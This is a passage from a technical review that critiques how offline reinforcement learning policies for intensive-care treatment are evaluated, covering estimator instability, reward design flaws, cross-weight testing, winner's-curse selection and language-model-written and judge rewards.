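Under NEWS2 the weighted policy scored −3.78, just ahead of DQN at −3.79 and well ahead of the clinicians at −4.39. Luo and colleagues say this policy draws each treatment as often as it occurs in the training data, but the probabilities they print don't fit that description. They give "neither drug" a probability of 0.14%, although a policy of always giving neither drug matches the clinicians far better than the weighted policy does. The printed probabilities look more like inverse frequencies, which would mean the policy most often draws the treatments clinicians use least.

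Either choosing doses without looking at the patient is better than intensive care as doctors practise it, or the comparison is flawed. Luo and colleagues attribute the result to the estimator. The reward could also be at fault, since NEWS2 penalises death so lightly, but the survival column suggests the estimator is the problem. The WIS weights don't depend on the reward, so the weighted policy's three scores use the same patients with the same weights. Its survival score of 86.87 equals 100 × 0.99<sup>14</sup>, the return of a patient who survives with a record of 15 steps, so patients who died evidently carried almost no weight.

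The no-drug policy's score of 84.29 is 100 × 0.99<sup>17</sup>, the return for a survivor whose record fills the whole 72-hour window. Taken literally, this means everyone would survive without either drug, whereas the clinicians' 61.54 corresponds to a death rate of about 14%. BCQ and the policy that picks between the two extremes have the same scores as the no-drug policy, to two decimals, under all three rewards. Most likely one patient, or a few similar ones, received neither drug for three days, survived, and dominated all three estimates. Luo and colleagues had the same problem as Gottesman and colleagues, whose estimates also favoured never treating anyone.

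CQL's win under the survival reward looks doubtful for the same reason. If the no-drug estimate already implies that everyone survives, CQL's extra five points must come from survivors with shorter records, whose final +100 is discounted less, rather than from saving more patients.

Two further results show how unstable these estimates are. Averaging over resampled sets of patients cut the weighted policy's survival score from 86.87 to 54.60 and moved its NEWS2 score to −4.73, below the clinicians' score. The random policy scored 88.59 in one subgroup and −94.09 in another, while the clinicians' returns there were 78.97 and 67.49. Luo and colleagues also recalibrated their model of the clinicians' behaviour so that its probabilities would better match observed frequencies, but the largest weights grew and the weighted policy still scored −3.78 under NEWS2.

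Comparison with a naive baseline can reveal a bad estimator, but an estimator that ranks random treatment below the doctors may still be wrong about DQN. The imitation policy provides a second check, since a policy that copies clinicians should have roughly their value. Under NEWS2, WIS gives similar values of −4.22 for the imitation policy and −4.39 for the clinicians, but under the survival reward it gives 86.66 and 61.54.

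### Errors that depend on the reward

The doubly robust estimates fail the imitation check under every reward. They overestimate the imitator's return under NEWS2 (−0.36, against the clinicians' −4.39) and underestimate it under the survival reward (−0.54, against the clinicians' 61.54). They also rank the policy of giving every patient the maximum doses second among the ten policies under all three rewards.

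Part of the problem is the model of future returns. Luo and colleagues plotted its errors, which peaked around 100 for the survival reward and around 15 for the SOFA-lactate reward. These are the sizes of the final rewards for survival or death. A model that predicts about zero for a patient whose stay ends in +100 or −100 is off by about 100. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned to predict how stays end. Under NEWS2 the final reward is 0 or −1, no larger than the penalties along the way, and no such peak appeared. The NEWS2 estimates can still be inaccurate, as the imitator's −0.36 shows, but changing the reward changes the errors of the evaluation as well as the policy.

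Comparing rewards by the estimated success of their policies may favor a reward with small, steady steps because its values are easier to estimate.

### What a column can show

Every number within one column of the table estimates the same quantity, so if the estimates were reliable, the experiment would show which algorithm does best once somebody has chosen a reward. It can't show which reward to choose, because scores under different rewards aren't comparable. The clinicians' scores are −4.39, 61.54 and 9.47 under the three rewards, even though they gave the same care to the same patients.

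Luo and colleagues trained each of the four algorithms under each of the three rewards, which gave them most of what they would need to compare the rewards. They could have estimated mortality under each of the three DQN policies. They were studying a different question, and the published tables don't include those estimates.

The agreement metrics have the same meaning in every column. DQN's F1 score was 0.06 under NEWS2, 0.20 under the survival reward and 0.17 under the SOFA-lactate reward. CQL's was highest under NEWS2, at 0.33, compared with 0.24 under the survival reward and 0.26 under the SOFA-lactate reward. IQL's stayed between 0.32 and 0.34. The reward evidently changed what some algorithms prescribed, but these scores don't measure whether patients would benefit.

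The subgroup results are also inconclusive. Among patients who improved quickly but erratically, CQL scored −1.90 under NEWS2, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the clinicians. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning could help particular kinds of patient. However, they formed the subgroups from changes in NEWS2 *during* the stay, so a doctor can't know a patient's subgroup on admission, and the treatment itself may affect it. They suggest grouping patients by their initial state in future work, which would avoid the problem.

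### How far policies move when the reward changes

In an earlier study, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues measured the effect of the reward on prescriptions more directly by changing one component of a typical sepsis set-up at a time. They used data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, one-hour steps and a refined version of DQN. Their baseline reward is based on each step's improvement in the predicted odds of surviving 30 days. The alternative is a long-term reward based on how long the patient lived and, for those who survived a year, their SOFA score at the end of the stay.

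Lu and colleagues compared the policies by how often each recommended each dose, a measure that means the same thing whatever reward a policy was trained on. Doctors gave the highest band of fluids in 10% of steps. The policy trained on the baseline reward recommended it in 13%, and one trained on a long-term reward recommended it in 40%. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain this gap, because the baseline policy recommended the highest band in between 6% and 14% of steps across five restarts. Policies trained on long-term rewards also varied more between restarts.

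Lu and colleagues also changed how they trained and selected policies when they changed the reward. For the long-term rewards, they stopped training after 15,000 steps instead of 100,000 to prevent overfitting. They also had to choose among restarts differently, because their usual doubly robust estimator was unworkable for those rewards.

There is also a problem with the long-term reward itself. As printed, it is

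$$U=\begin{cases}\log\left(1+\dfrac{24-Y}{C}\right) & \text{if the patient survives a year,}\\[2ex]\log\left(1+\dfrac{H}{8760}\right) & \text{if the patient dies after } H \text{ hours,}\end{cases}$$

where $Y$ is the final SOFA score, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and $C$ sets how much the SOFA score matters. The 40% figure comes from $C=100$. With that value, a patient who leaves with a SOFA score of 4 and survives the year earns log 1.2, or 0.18. A patient who dies after six months earns log 1.5, or 0.41. If Lu and colleagues trained on the formula as printed, the aggressive use of fluids may owe something to a reward that often pays more for death than for survival. They did find more frequent high doses of fluid at every value of $C$ they tried, so the long horizon may still play a part.

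Other choices changed the policy just as much. Leaving past treatments out of the patient's state raised the share of maximum fluid doses from 13% to 38%, with no change in the form of the reward. In another version of the network, the same omission produced a policy that recommended the highest vasopressor dose in 60% of steps and the highest fluid dose equally often. Lu and colleagues estimated this policy's average value at 9.8, higher than the 3.6 for the version that included past treatments, even though they call giving drugs at every step "an obviously harmful strategy".

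Their results show that a comparison of rewards has to hold everything else fixed, including the state, the time step and the way of choosing among restarts. They were not trying to find the best reward, and they could not have identified it from dose frequencies.

### Later responses

Researchers have since handled these warnings in different ways. Sun and Tang kept WIS but capped the weights and reported the effective sample size (ESS), which is not among Luo and colleagues' nine metrics. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* rejected importance sampling because its ESS was so small. Tan and colleagues gave up off-policy evaluation and included a random policy as a sanity check. They cite Luo and colleagues on how sensitive policies are to hand-written rewards.

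Another response is to test policies on simulated patients, as Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *DTR-Bench*. A simulator can run any policy directly, so researchers don't have to reweight old records. But if the simulator is built from hospital data, its developers still have to decide how patients respond to treatments that doctors rarely gave.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines this problem in ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from MIMIC-III. The simulator has 17,825 combinations of patient state and treatment, but the records support estimates for only 2,238. By default, it treats each of the others as the average of the well-recorded treatments for that state. A random policy then has a 78.0% survival rate, almost the same as the clinicians' 78.2%. Under an alternative rule that makes every poorly recorded treatment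 fatal, the random policy's survival rate falls to 0.8%. The clinicians' rate falls to 41.6%, because nearly half of their simulated stays include at least one such treatment.

Alif and colleagues propose reporting a range for each policy and calling one policy better than another only when its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. The lower end comes from the rule that assumes death, and the usual upper end comes from the averaging rule, which is valid only if rarely given treatments are no better than the common ones. Of the 18 other policies they compared, 12 beat the random policy with that assumption and none did without it.

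## Ventilator policies tested under each other's reward weights

Luo and colleagues scored each policy only under its own training reward. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, also scored policies under one another's rewards, which they call cross off-policy evaluation, or cross-OPE. Their six rewards share one formula and differ only in how much a patient's breathing during the stay counts relative to how the stay ends.

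### The reward and its six weights

The patients had severe COVID-19 and needed mechanical ventilation in Dutch intensive care units. Every hour, a policy sets the PEEP, which is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath, and the FiO2, which is the fraction of oxygen in the gas it delivers. Parts of the lung collapse if PEEP is too low, and the heart pumps less blood if it is too high. Too little oxygen damages the organs, while too much is toxic to the lungs. Doctors have not agreed on the best values for either.

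The supplement, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, gives the reward as

$$r_t = w\,r^{\text{int}}_t + r^{\text{term}}_t ,$$

where the second term is zero until the last step. The intermediate part, $r^{\text{int}}$, rests on two measures of gas exchange. The P/F ratio is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by FiO2, and higher is better. Dead space is the part of each breath that removes no carbon dioxide. An hour with a P/F ratio above 300 earns 3 points, and the other items add or subtract 1 or 2.

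The terminal reward is much larger. A death in intensive care subtracts 300 points in the first three days, 200 in the rest of the first week, 100 from then until day 28, and 200 after that. Survivors earn up to 150 points for leaving intensive care quickly and another 150 for going home. Roggeveen and colleagues had too little data on quality of life, so they used length of stay as a proxy.

The weight $w$ takes the values 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. A patient who spends five days with a P/F ratio above 300 collects 360 intermediate points before weighting, or 90 at a weight of 0.25 and 2,880 at a weight of 8. The best possible ending is worth 300 points, so at a weight of 8 survival can become a small part of the total reward. Even at a weight of 1, an extra day with a P/F ratio above 300 earns 72 points, more than the 50 that a survivor loses by leaving intensive care just after the third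 day instead of just before it.

### From 138,240 policies to 9,635

Roggeveen and colleagues had 1,118 admissions and set aside 30% of them, about 335, for testing. They trained 69,120 neural networks, varying the weight, the size of the network and many training settings. Each network yielded two policies, for a total of 138,240. The "greedy" policy always takes the treatment with the highest predicted return, while the "king-knight" policy moves at most one step from the current setting, roughly as a king moves in chess. Roggeveen and colleagues estimated the policies' values with MAGIC, a method that blends importance weighting with a model's predictions.

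In the first round, 17,182 policies (12%) passed under their own training reward. Passing probably required a higher estimated value than the doctors'. In the second round, Roggeveen and colleagues scored each of these policies at the other five weights, and 9,635 (56%) passed. They chose the top 100 for closer inspection.

They suggest that the 44% that failed may be overfitted or generalise poorly. Generalising here refers only to different weights, since nothing else changes between the rounds. The counts pool all six training weights, so they don't show which weight produced the best policies.

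### Why two weights are enough

Let $I(\pi)$ be the average total of intermediate points under policy $\pi$, before weighting, and let $T(\pi)$ be the average terminal reward, both discounted. The value at weight $w$ is then $V_w(\pi)=w\,I(\pi)+T(\pi)$, and the difference between two policies is

$$D(w)=V_w(\pi)-V_w(\pi')=w\,\Delta I+\Delta T .$$

This is a straight line in $w$. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the general result for any reward that is a weighted sum of separate goals. If $\pi$ is better at both 0.25 and 8, the line is above zero at both ends and so at every point between them. The four middle weights can't change the verdict. The two ends also determine both parts:

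$$\Delta I=\frac{D(8)-D(0.25)}{7.75},\qquad \Delta T=D(0.25)-0.25\,\Delta I .$$

Reporting $\Delta I$ and $\Delta T$ therefore carries the same information as all six scores, and readers can apply any weight they like.

Estimates from weighted importance sampling (WIS) also lie on a straight line, because the weights WIS gives patients don't depend on the reward. MAGIC estimates may not, because MAGIC chooses its blend partly by how noisy the estimates are, which varies with the reward. If a policy passed at both ends and failed in the middle, the estimator would be the cause.

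The lines are easy to see in the results of *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025). Bansal and Sharma trained three policies on a reward that weights mortality and length of stay equally, then scored them under eleven weightings of the two. Some of their fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates are below, with higher scores better.

| Weight on mortality | Imitation of clinicians | Conservative Q-learning | Double deep Q-network |
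|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.567 |
| 0.4 | 0.572 | 0.555 | 0.570 |
| 0.5 | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.502 | 0.574 |

Each score at 0.5 is the average of the two end scores, up to rounding. Imitation scores higher than conservative Q-learning at both ends and at all nine mixes between. The ranking of imitation and the double deep Q-network reverses between 0.4 and 0.5, so the choice between those two depends on how much one cares about mortality. Rankings also depend on the estimator. On mortality alone, WIS gives imitation 0.045 and conservative Q-learning 0.883, the opposite order from FQE.

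Bansal and Sharma also tested a method that takes the reward mix as an input and follows a different policy for each mix. Its FQE scores at mortality weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 were 0.588, 0.643 and 0.612. But the score of the policy it used at 0.1 changes linearly with the mortality weight, so that policy must score at least 0.643 at either 0 or 0.2, where it would beat the policy made for that mix. Scoring policies at one another's weights is a good way to find this kind of failure.

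### Passing the test while losing patients

The lowest weight that Roggeveen and colleagues tried was 0.25, so no round used the terminal reward alone. An example with two invented policies, C and D, each compared with the doctors, shows why this matters.

| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Change in intermediate points, $\Delta I$ | +100 | −4 |
| Change in terminal reward, $\Delta T$ | −20 | +20 |
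| Difference at weight 0.25 | +5 | +19 |
| Difference at weight 1 | +80 | +16 |
| Difference at weight 8 | +780 | −12 |

Policy C passes at all six weights, while policy D fails at the highest. A patient who leaves intensive care in the third week and goes home earns 200 points, and one who dies there that week loses 100, a difference of about 300. If the whole change in terminal reward came from patients moving between these two outcomes, C would cause roughly 7 more deaths per 100 patients and D would prevent about the same number. C offsets the lost reward with about 33 more hours per patient at a P/F ratio above 300. D fails by the equivalent of less than an hour and a half in that range.

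If the value estimates were exact, any policy that beats the doctors at one weight and loses to them at another would have to be better on one part of the reward and worse on the other. Some of the 7,547 rejected policies may have been like D. Cross-OPE detects policies whose advantage over the doctors depends on a particular weighting, but whether that is a defect depends on which weighting is right.

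### Faults that all six rewards share

Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-OPE requires each part of the reward to be clinically desirable by itself. The printed formula may not meet that condition. For patients with a P/F ratio below 300, it subtracts a point when the ratio rises by more than 20% and adds one when it falls by more than 20%. The dead-space terms also look reversed. This could be a misprint, or "relative change" could be measured from the new value back to the old one. But if the signs in the code were wrong, all six reward functions would give points for some kinds of deterioration, and a policy that had learned to cause it could pass under all six.

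Even with the right signs, the P/F ratio is an awkward target because the policy sets its denominator, FiO2. Suppose a policy cuts FiO2 from 0.5 to 0.4 and the oxygen pressure in the blood falls from 80 to 72 mmHg. The ratio rises from 160 to 180 even though the blood now carries less oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues cite an article by Spinelli and Mauri titled *Why improved PF ratio should not be our target when treating ARDS*. ARDS is the form of lung failure that these patients had.

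One model in the top tenth, with only positive results in both rounds, predicted unusually low returns for a PEEP of 10–14 combined with 80–100% oxygen, so a policy based on it would rarely choose that setting. Its predictions were not unusually low for a PEEP above 14 with the same oxygen, which is a more intensive setting. The low predictions are therefore hard to explain just by how ill patients are when they need that much oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues found the problem by plotting the predictions for each setting, and say it could rule the model out for clinical use.

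The other new measure, delta-Q, is the model's predicted return for the policy's treatment minus its predicted return for the doctor's. The paper treats a positive delta-Q as a sign that the policy's choice might be better. But delta-Q can never be negative for a greedy policy, because the policy always picks the treatment with the highest predicted return. This is another case of reward circularity, and a badly wrong model would give equally encouraging figures.

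### Later ventilator studies

Cross-OPE seems to have had little influence so far, and more recent ventilator studies have balanced rewards in other ways. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes the balance in advance. Its intermediate reward weights a severity score and driving pressure (the pressure that inflates the lungs) at 0.5 each, and its terminal reward is +1 if the patient survives to 90 days and −1 otherwise.

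Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, argue that it is hard to combine a reward for the patient's outcome with rewards for safe blood gases and vital signs, because either kind can dominate the other. For the outcome, they replace mortality with ventilator-free days, which in the simplest case are 28 or 30 minus the days spent on the ventilator. They add up to one point per step for keeping blood gases and vital signs in a safe range, then subtract one point per step so that a policy can't gain from those points by prolonging the stay.

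They also add the ventilator-free days to the reward at every step, instead of once at the end, to keep its two parts in balance. This brings back the problem that longer ventilation can bring a higher total reward. Ignoring discounting, the total for a patient who stays in the safe range throughout is proportional to the days on the ventilator times the ventilator-free days. With a 28-day limit, that is 2 × 26 = 52 for two days of ventilation and 14 × 14 = 196 for fourteen. Adding the ventilator-free days only once, which Yousuf and colleagues also describe as an option, would avoid this.

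### Picking winners from a large field

The systematic review *Does reinforcement learning improve outcomes for critically ill patients* (2024) found that every study reported policies better than the clinicians', in each case based on retrospective off-policy evaluation. It rated the risk of bias as high in all of them, mainly because of how they evaluated policies. One source of bias is choosing the policy with the best estimate, since a high estimate is partly due to chance. If all 138,240 policies were exactly as good as the doctors and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the policy with the best estimate would appear to beat the doctors by about 4.4 standard errors. The real policies resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but about 335 test patients are few for so many comparisons.

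In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers shows that this can happen with only 40 policies, which were trained on the ±100 survival reward to set driving pressure. The highest estimate on the test patients rose as Volkers built more models, and after 20 models it seemed to show an improvement on the doctors. Yet 47.5% of the policies showed no improvement. Two of the 1,457 test patients carried 71% of the weight in one of the high estimates.

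Scoring the policies again at other weights gives little protection against a lucky result, because it uses the same patients. If two lucky survivors dominate a policy's score at a weight of 1, they will probably dominate it at 8 too. A better check is to score the chosen policy on new patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports such a check for one of 200 trained models, chosen because it had the highest lower confidence bound on the internal test set. On those same patients, the model's estimated value was 1.29 points above the clinicians' (0.0 against −1.29). In an external dataset, the gap was 0.39 (−0.63 against −1.02). Differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the drop.

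Testing on new patients doesn't solve the problem if the evaluation relies on a model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities under conditions in which no placement policy could do better than chance. Model-based evaluation still produced estimates of employment gains of around 60%. They also prove that using separate data and models for learning and evaluation doesn't prevent this, because both models can make the same mistakes where data are scarce, and the policy will favour choices whose benefits the models overestimate. Importance weighting on new data avoids this when the treatment probabilities are known, as in a randomised trial, but researchers using hospital records have to estimate them.

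*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes addressing the problem during training by searching for policies that balance a large expected gain against the chance that a later test will confirm it. However, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, picking the best of a set of policies from old data is as hard as estimating their values, which limits what better selection methods can achieve.

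## Critical-care policies scored by a separate judge reward

Roggeveen and colleagues scored their policies under six rewards, all of which they had also used for training. Xu and colleagues trained policies under eight rewards and scored them all under a ninth, the judge reward, which they had not used for training. A language model produced the judge reward, and language models also produced five of the eight training rewards.

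### How medR builds a reward

The method that Xu and colleagues propose, medR, is meant to replace hand-written rewards. A language model picks a few measurements that matter for the disease, such as lactate, urine output and blood pressure for sepsis. It then writes 20 candidate reward functions of the form

$$r_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t).$$

The potential $\Phi$ rates the patient's condition. It gives less credit for measurements that are hours old and shrinks as the stay goes on, so early recovery earns more reward. $C$ penalizes the dose, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The formula has no term for death because Xu and colleagues treat mortality as fitness rather than reward.

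The chosen candidate has the best balance of three correlations, all calculated from the clinicians' records. They correlate each stay's total reward with the patient's outcome, with how up to date the measurements were, and with how much the patient improved for the dose given.

### One score for every policy

The experiments cover fluids and vasopressors in sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilator settings (2,168 patients), and the intensity of renal replacement therapy, which replaces the function of failing kidneys (857 patients). Besides two versions of medR, Xu and colleagues tested three hand-written rewards. The outcome reward gives +100 for survival and −100 for death, the process reward tracks the patient's condition during treatment, and the mixed reward combines them. They also tested rewards produced by a language model in two other ways. For "assigned credit", the model processed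 each patient's record, including the outcome, and divided +15 or −15 among the steps it identified as decisive. For "direct code", a model wrote a reward function in a single attempt, without medR's instructions.

They then estimated every policy's value by weighted importance sampling (WIS), under a reward generated by DeepSeek-R1, which had produced none of the training rewards. Higher scores are better, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

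| Training reward | Sepsis | Renal replacement | Ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians) | −54.50 (−55.49, −53.51) | −87.61 (−92.51, −82.83) | −56.94 (−57.29, −56.59) |
| Outcome | −45.34 (−46.53, −44.02) | −34.95 (−51.31, −17.35) | −31.06 (−32.90, −29.20) |
| Process | −13.12 (−14.03, −12.24) | −38.97 (−51.82, −26.13) | −24.97 (−26.47, −23.59) |
| Mixed | −17.73 (−18.93, −16.63) | −35.57 (−51.75, −19.90) | −24.30 (−25.59, −23.20) |
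| Assigned credit | −17.86 (−18.88, −17.11) | −38.98 (−52.63, −25.34) | −20.72 (−22.89, −18.82) |
| Direct code, GPT-5 | −28.68 (−31.08, −25.75) | −39.90 (−53.42, −26.37) | −21.97 (−24.73, −19.34) |
| Direct code, Qwen3-Max | −15.17 (−15.82, −14.52) | −41.15 (−53.77, −27.98) | −24.06 (−26.98, −22.04) |
| medR, GPT-OSS-20B | −12.44 (−13.23, −11.64) | −39.49 (−52.37, −26.61) | −18.42 (−20.13, −16.71) |
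| medR, GPT-4 | −12.37 (−13.12, −11.63) | −34.73 (−52.70, −16.53) | −18.96 (−20.77, −17.13) |

In sepsis, medR scores far higher than the outcome reward but only slightly higher than the process reward, and the intervals for medR and the process reward overlap. In renal replacement, the GPT-4 version of medR scores 0.22 points higher than the outcome reward, but the intervals are more than 30 points wide. medR's advantage is clearest in ventilation, where its intervals lie entirely above those of all three hand-written rewards.

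### Percentage gains on an arbitrary scale

Xu and colleagues summarise these results as WIS scores 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than the clinicians'. For sepsis, the calculation is

$$\frac{54.50-12.37}{54.50}=77.3\%.$$

Suppose the judge reward also gave every patient 100 points on arrival. No treatment decision would change, but the clinicians would score 45.50 and medR 87.63, a gain of about 93%. With 55 points on arrival, the clinicians would score 0.50 and medR 42.63, a gain of more than 8,000%. The gap between them is 42.13 points with or without the added points.

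The ratio of two policies' leads over the clinicians is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the score's zero point or units. In sepsis, the process-reward policy's lead is 98% as large as the medR policy's, and the outcome-reward policy's lead is 22% as large. The outcome-reward policy's figure rises to 68% in ventilation and to more than 99% in renal replacement. This suggests that most of the apparent improvement in sepsis comes from using any reasonable reward with intermediate feedback, and that medR adds little beyond that.

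### What the judge reward measures

Using a single judge reward avoids the ill-posed comparison that Tan and colleagues objected to. Because the judge reward was not used in training, no policy could score highest simply by having been trained to maximise it. But the scores are only as meaningful as the judge reward, and the paper does not give its formula. The paper also does not say whether DeepSeek-R1 wrote a function or assigned points to steps directly, or whether it worked from medR's instructions.

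The appendix includes a sample medR reward for sepsis, which subtracts at most 0.5 points an hour for drugs and keeps the potential between 0 and 1. Even without discounting, its total over a 72-hour record can't fall below about −38. The clinicians average −54.50 under the judge reward, so the judge reward must differ from the sample in form or scale.

The judge reward could still introduce reward circularity indirectly, by sharing medR's penalty for giving drugs. Xu and colleagues report that policies trained on hand-written rewards tended to give higher doses than medR's policies. If DeepSeek-R1's reward also penalised doses, medR's policies would score higher for giving less treatment, whether or not patients did better.

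A judge model from another company can still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing, and more accurate models had more similar errors. A model used as a judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores and the judged model's similarity to the judge, and the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

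These studies concern judges that mark answers or written work, so they apply to treatment policies only by analogy. The sample medR reward, for instance, sets the ideal mean blood pressure at 75 mmHg. If DeepSeek-R1's reward used a similar target and a lower pressure were just as safe, both rewards would favour unnecessary vasopressor use.

The table gives mixed evidence of such bias. In ventilation, all five policies trained on model-made rewards outscored all three trained on hand-written ones. But in sepsis, the policy trained on the hand-written process reward outscored those trained on both direct-code rewards and the assigned-credit reward. The judge reward evidently doesn't favour everything a language model produced, but it may favour the particular features of medR.

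A model-written reward can also miss the clinical goal. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for simulated tasks in which the true reward was known. They measured how similarly the two rewards ranked the same simulated histories, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. When given a detailed description of the true reward for insulin dosing, Gemini wrote rewards that averaged 0.84 if the goal was to limit treatment costs and the risk of death, but 0.21 if it was to minimise health risks. The 0.21 had a standard error of 0.17 over three attempts, so a single attempt might have scored much higher or lower. A ranking of policies that stayed the same under several judge rewards, some written by clinicians, would be more convincing than one based on a single DeepSeek-R1 output.

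### How many patients are behind the scores

Xu and colleagues used one-hour steps, so the WIS weight for a full sepsis record is a product of 72 ratios, compared with 18 for the usual four-hour steps. Their best sepsis policy chose the same treatment as the clinicians in fewer than 28% of the hours for patients who survived. If such a policy is deterministic, hardly any patient's treatment can match it for all 72 hours, except perhaps when the treatment never changed.

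The paper reports no effective sample size (ESS), but the intervals allow a rough guess. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. If returns vary as much among the reweighted patients as among all test patients, then

$$\mathrm{ESS}\approx n\left(\frac{\text{width of the clinicians' interval}}{\text{width of the policy's interval}}\right)^2 .$$

The policy test set held a tenth of the patients, about 217 for ventilation and 86 for renal replacement. For the GPT-4 version of medR, the formula gives an ESS of about 8 for ventilation and 6 for renal replacement. For sepsis it gives about 1,300, which is impossible with only 750 patients. The sepsis patients who carry most of the weight must have had unusually similar returns. Luo and colleagues' estimates showed the same pattern when a few survivors who had received no drugs dominated them.

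Every learned policy in the table beats the clinicians, usually by a wide margin. Luo and colleagues found that policies that ignored the patient also beat the clinicians, but Xu and colleagues did not include a naive policy. A policy of never giving drugs would have been a particularly useful check, since it would score well if the judge reward penalised doses or if WIS favoured patients who were less ill.

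### Agreement with clinicians among survivors

Another test counts how often a policy's treatment matches the clinicians' in the records of patients who survived. Xu and colleagues take high agreement as a sign that the policy has learned safe and effective treatment from successful cases. In sepsis, the GPT-4 version of medR matched both drug doses in 27.70% of hours, compared with 27.54% for the process reward's policy and 25.37% for the outcome reward's. In renal replacement, medR led the outcome reward by more, 66.44% to 50.77%, but the standard deviations across training runs were 8 and 16 percentage points.

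Clinician agreement doesn't depend on the training reward's units, and it can expose a policy that departs wildly from normal practice. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still reports it alongside measures of policy quality and safety. But a policy that copied clinicians perfectly would score 100% without improving treatment. According to *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), advice has to be close enough to current practice to seem safe and different enough to help.

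Copying can also be harmful. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, warn that measures of imitation can't detect policies that have learned, from the records of patients moving to comfort care, to withdraw treatment. When they artificially changed patients' measurements, one system lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, contrary to guidelines.

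Counting only survivors removes most comfort-care patients from the test, but it doesn't show that the survivors received good treatment. Xu and colleagues argue against training on mortality because some patients survive poor decisions. The same problem applies here, since a policy that repeated those decisions would score higher on agreement.

### Validating a reward and validating a policy

For the remaining test, Xu and colleagues added up the medR reward over each recorded stay and plotted mortality against the total, looking for a steady fall in mortality as the total rose. Clinicians chose every treatment in these records, so the plot would be the same if nobody had trained a policy. It tests whether higher rewards go with better patient outcomes, but not whether a policy trained on the reward would help patients.

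A reward that tracks mortality well can still lead to a bad policy. For example, a reward that only subtracted points for each drug dose would probably track mortality quite well, because sicker patients receive more drugs, but the best policy under that reward would never treat anyone.

The sample medR reward for sepsis comes surprisingly close to this. Adding up its discounted terms over a 72-hour stay leaves

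$$\gamma^{72}\,\Phi(s_{72},72)-\Phi(s_0,0)-\sum_{t=0}^{71}\gamma^t C(a_t).$$

Treatment can add to the total reward only through the final potential. In the sample code, the potential halves every 48 hours, and with $\gamma=0.99$ a perfect final state adds at most $0.485\times0.354=0.17$ points. Three hours of the lowest vasopressor dose at the start of the stay subtract 0.19. Even if those three hours saved the patient's life, withholding the drug would score higher. The learning algorithm for sepsis, batch-constrained Q-learning, excludes treatments that clinicians rarely give in similar cases, which may have kept the trained policies from withholding the drug in such cases.

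The paper's results also show that a reward can correlate better with outcomes yet produce a policy that scores worse under the judge reward. In sepsis, the reward that GPT-5 wrote directly had a correlation of 0.73 with the outcome measure, higher than medR's 0.68. But its policy scored −28.68 under the judge reward, while the policy from the GPT-4 version of medR scored −12.37. The outcome reward tracks survival perfectly by construction, and its policy scored lowest of the eight. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their correlations "policy fitness" and use them to select medR's reward and to argue that it is superior.

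The outcome measure, as printed, can also penalize improvement. It adds 1 for survival to the share of hours in which the SOFA score is within 2 points of its starting value, regardless of the direction of change. A survivor who stays at a SOFA score of 12 therefore gets the maximum of 2, while one who improves from 12 to 4 halfway through the stay gets about 1.5.

Researchers outside medicine have encountered the same distinction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered training policies on their learned rewards and scoring them on the true reward, but compared the rewards' rankings instead because training required too much computation. They say they aimed for a well-aligned reward, not one that trains policies well. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the link between a reward and its policy's final performance "ambiguous" and recommends combining several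 kinds of evaluation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that, among rewards for training language models, accuracy on a standard benchmark was negatively correlated with the performance of the models trained on them.

One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that training applies a reward to the learner's own outputs, which may look quite unlike the benchmark's examples. Likewise, a treatment policy may take patients into states that are rare in the clinicians' records, and a good correlation in those records is little evidence that the reward is reliable in such states.

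Validating the policies would have required estimating what happens to patients under each one. Xu and colleagues had recorded deaths and WIS weights for every policy, enough to attempt this, but they report no mortality figure for any of the eight.

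## Policy values converted into mortality rates

Other researchers report a mortality rate for each policy, but many of them calculate it from the policy's estimated value. They use a curve that shows how often patients with a given return died, according to the hospital records.

### From a return to a death rate

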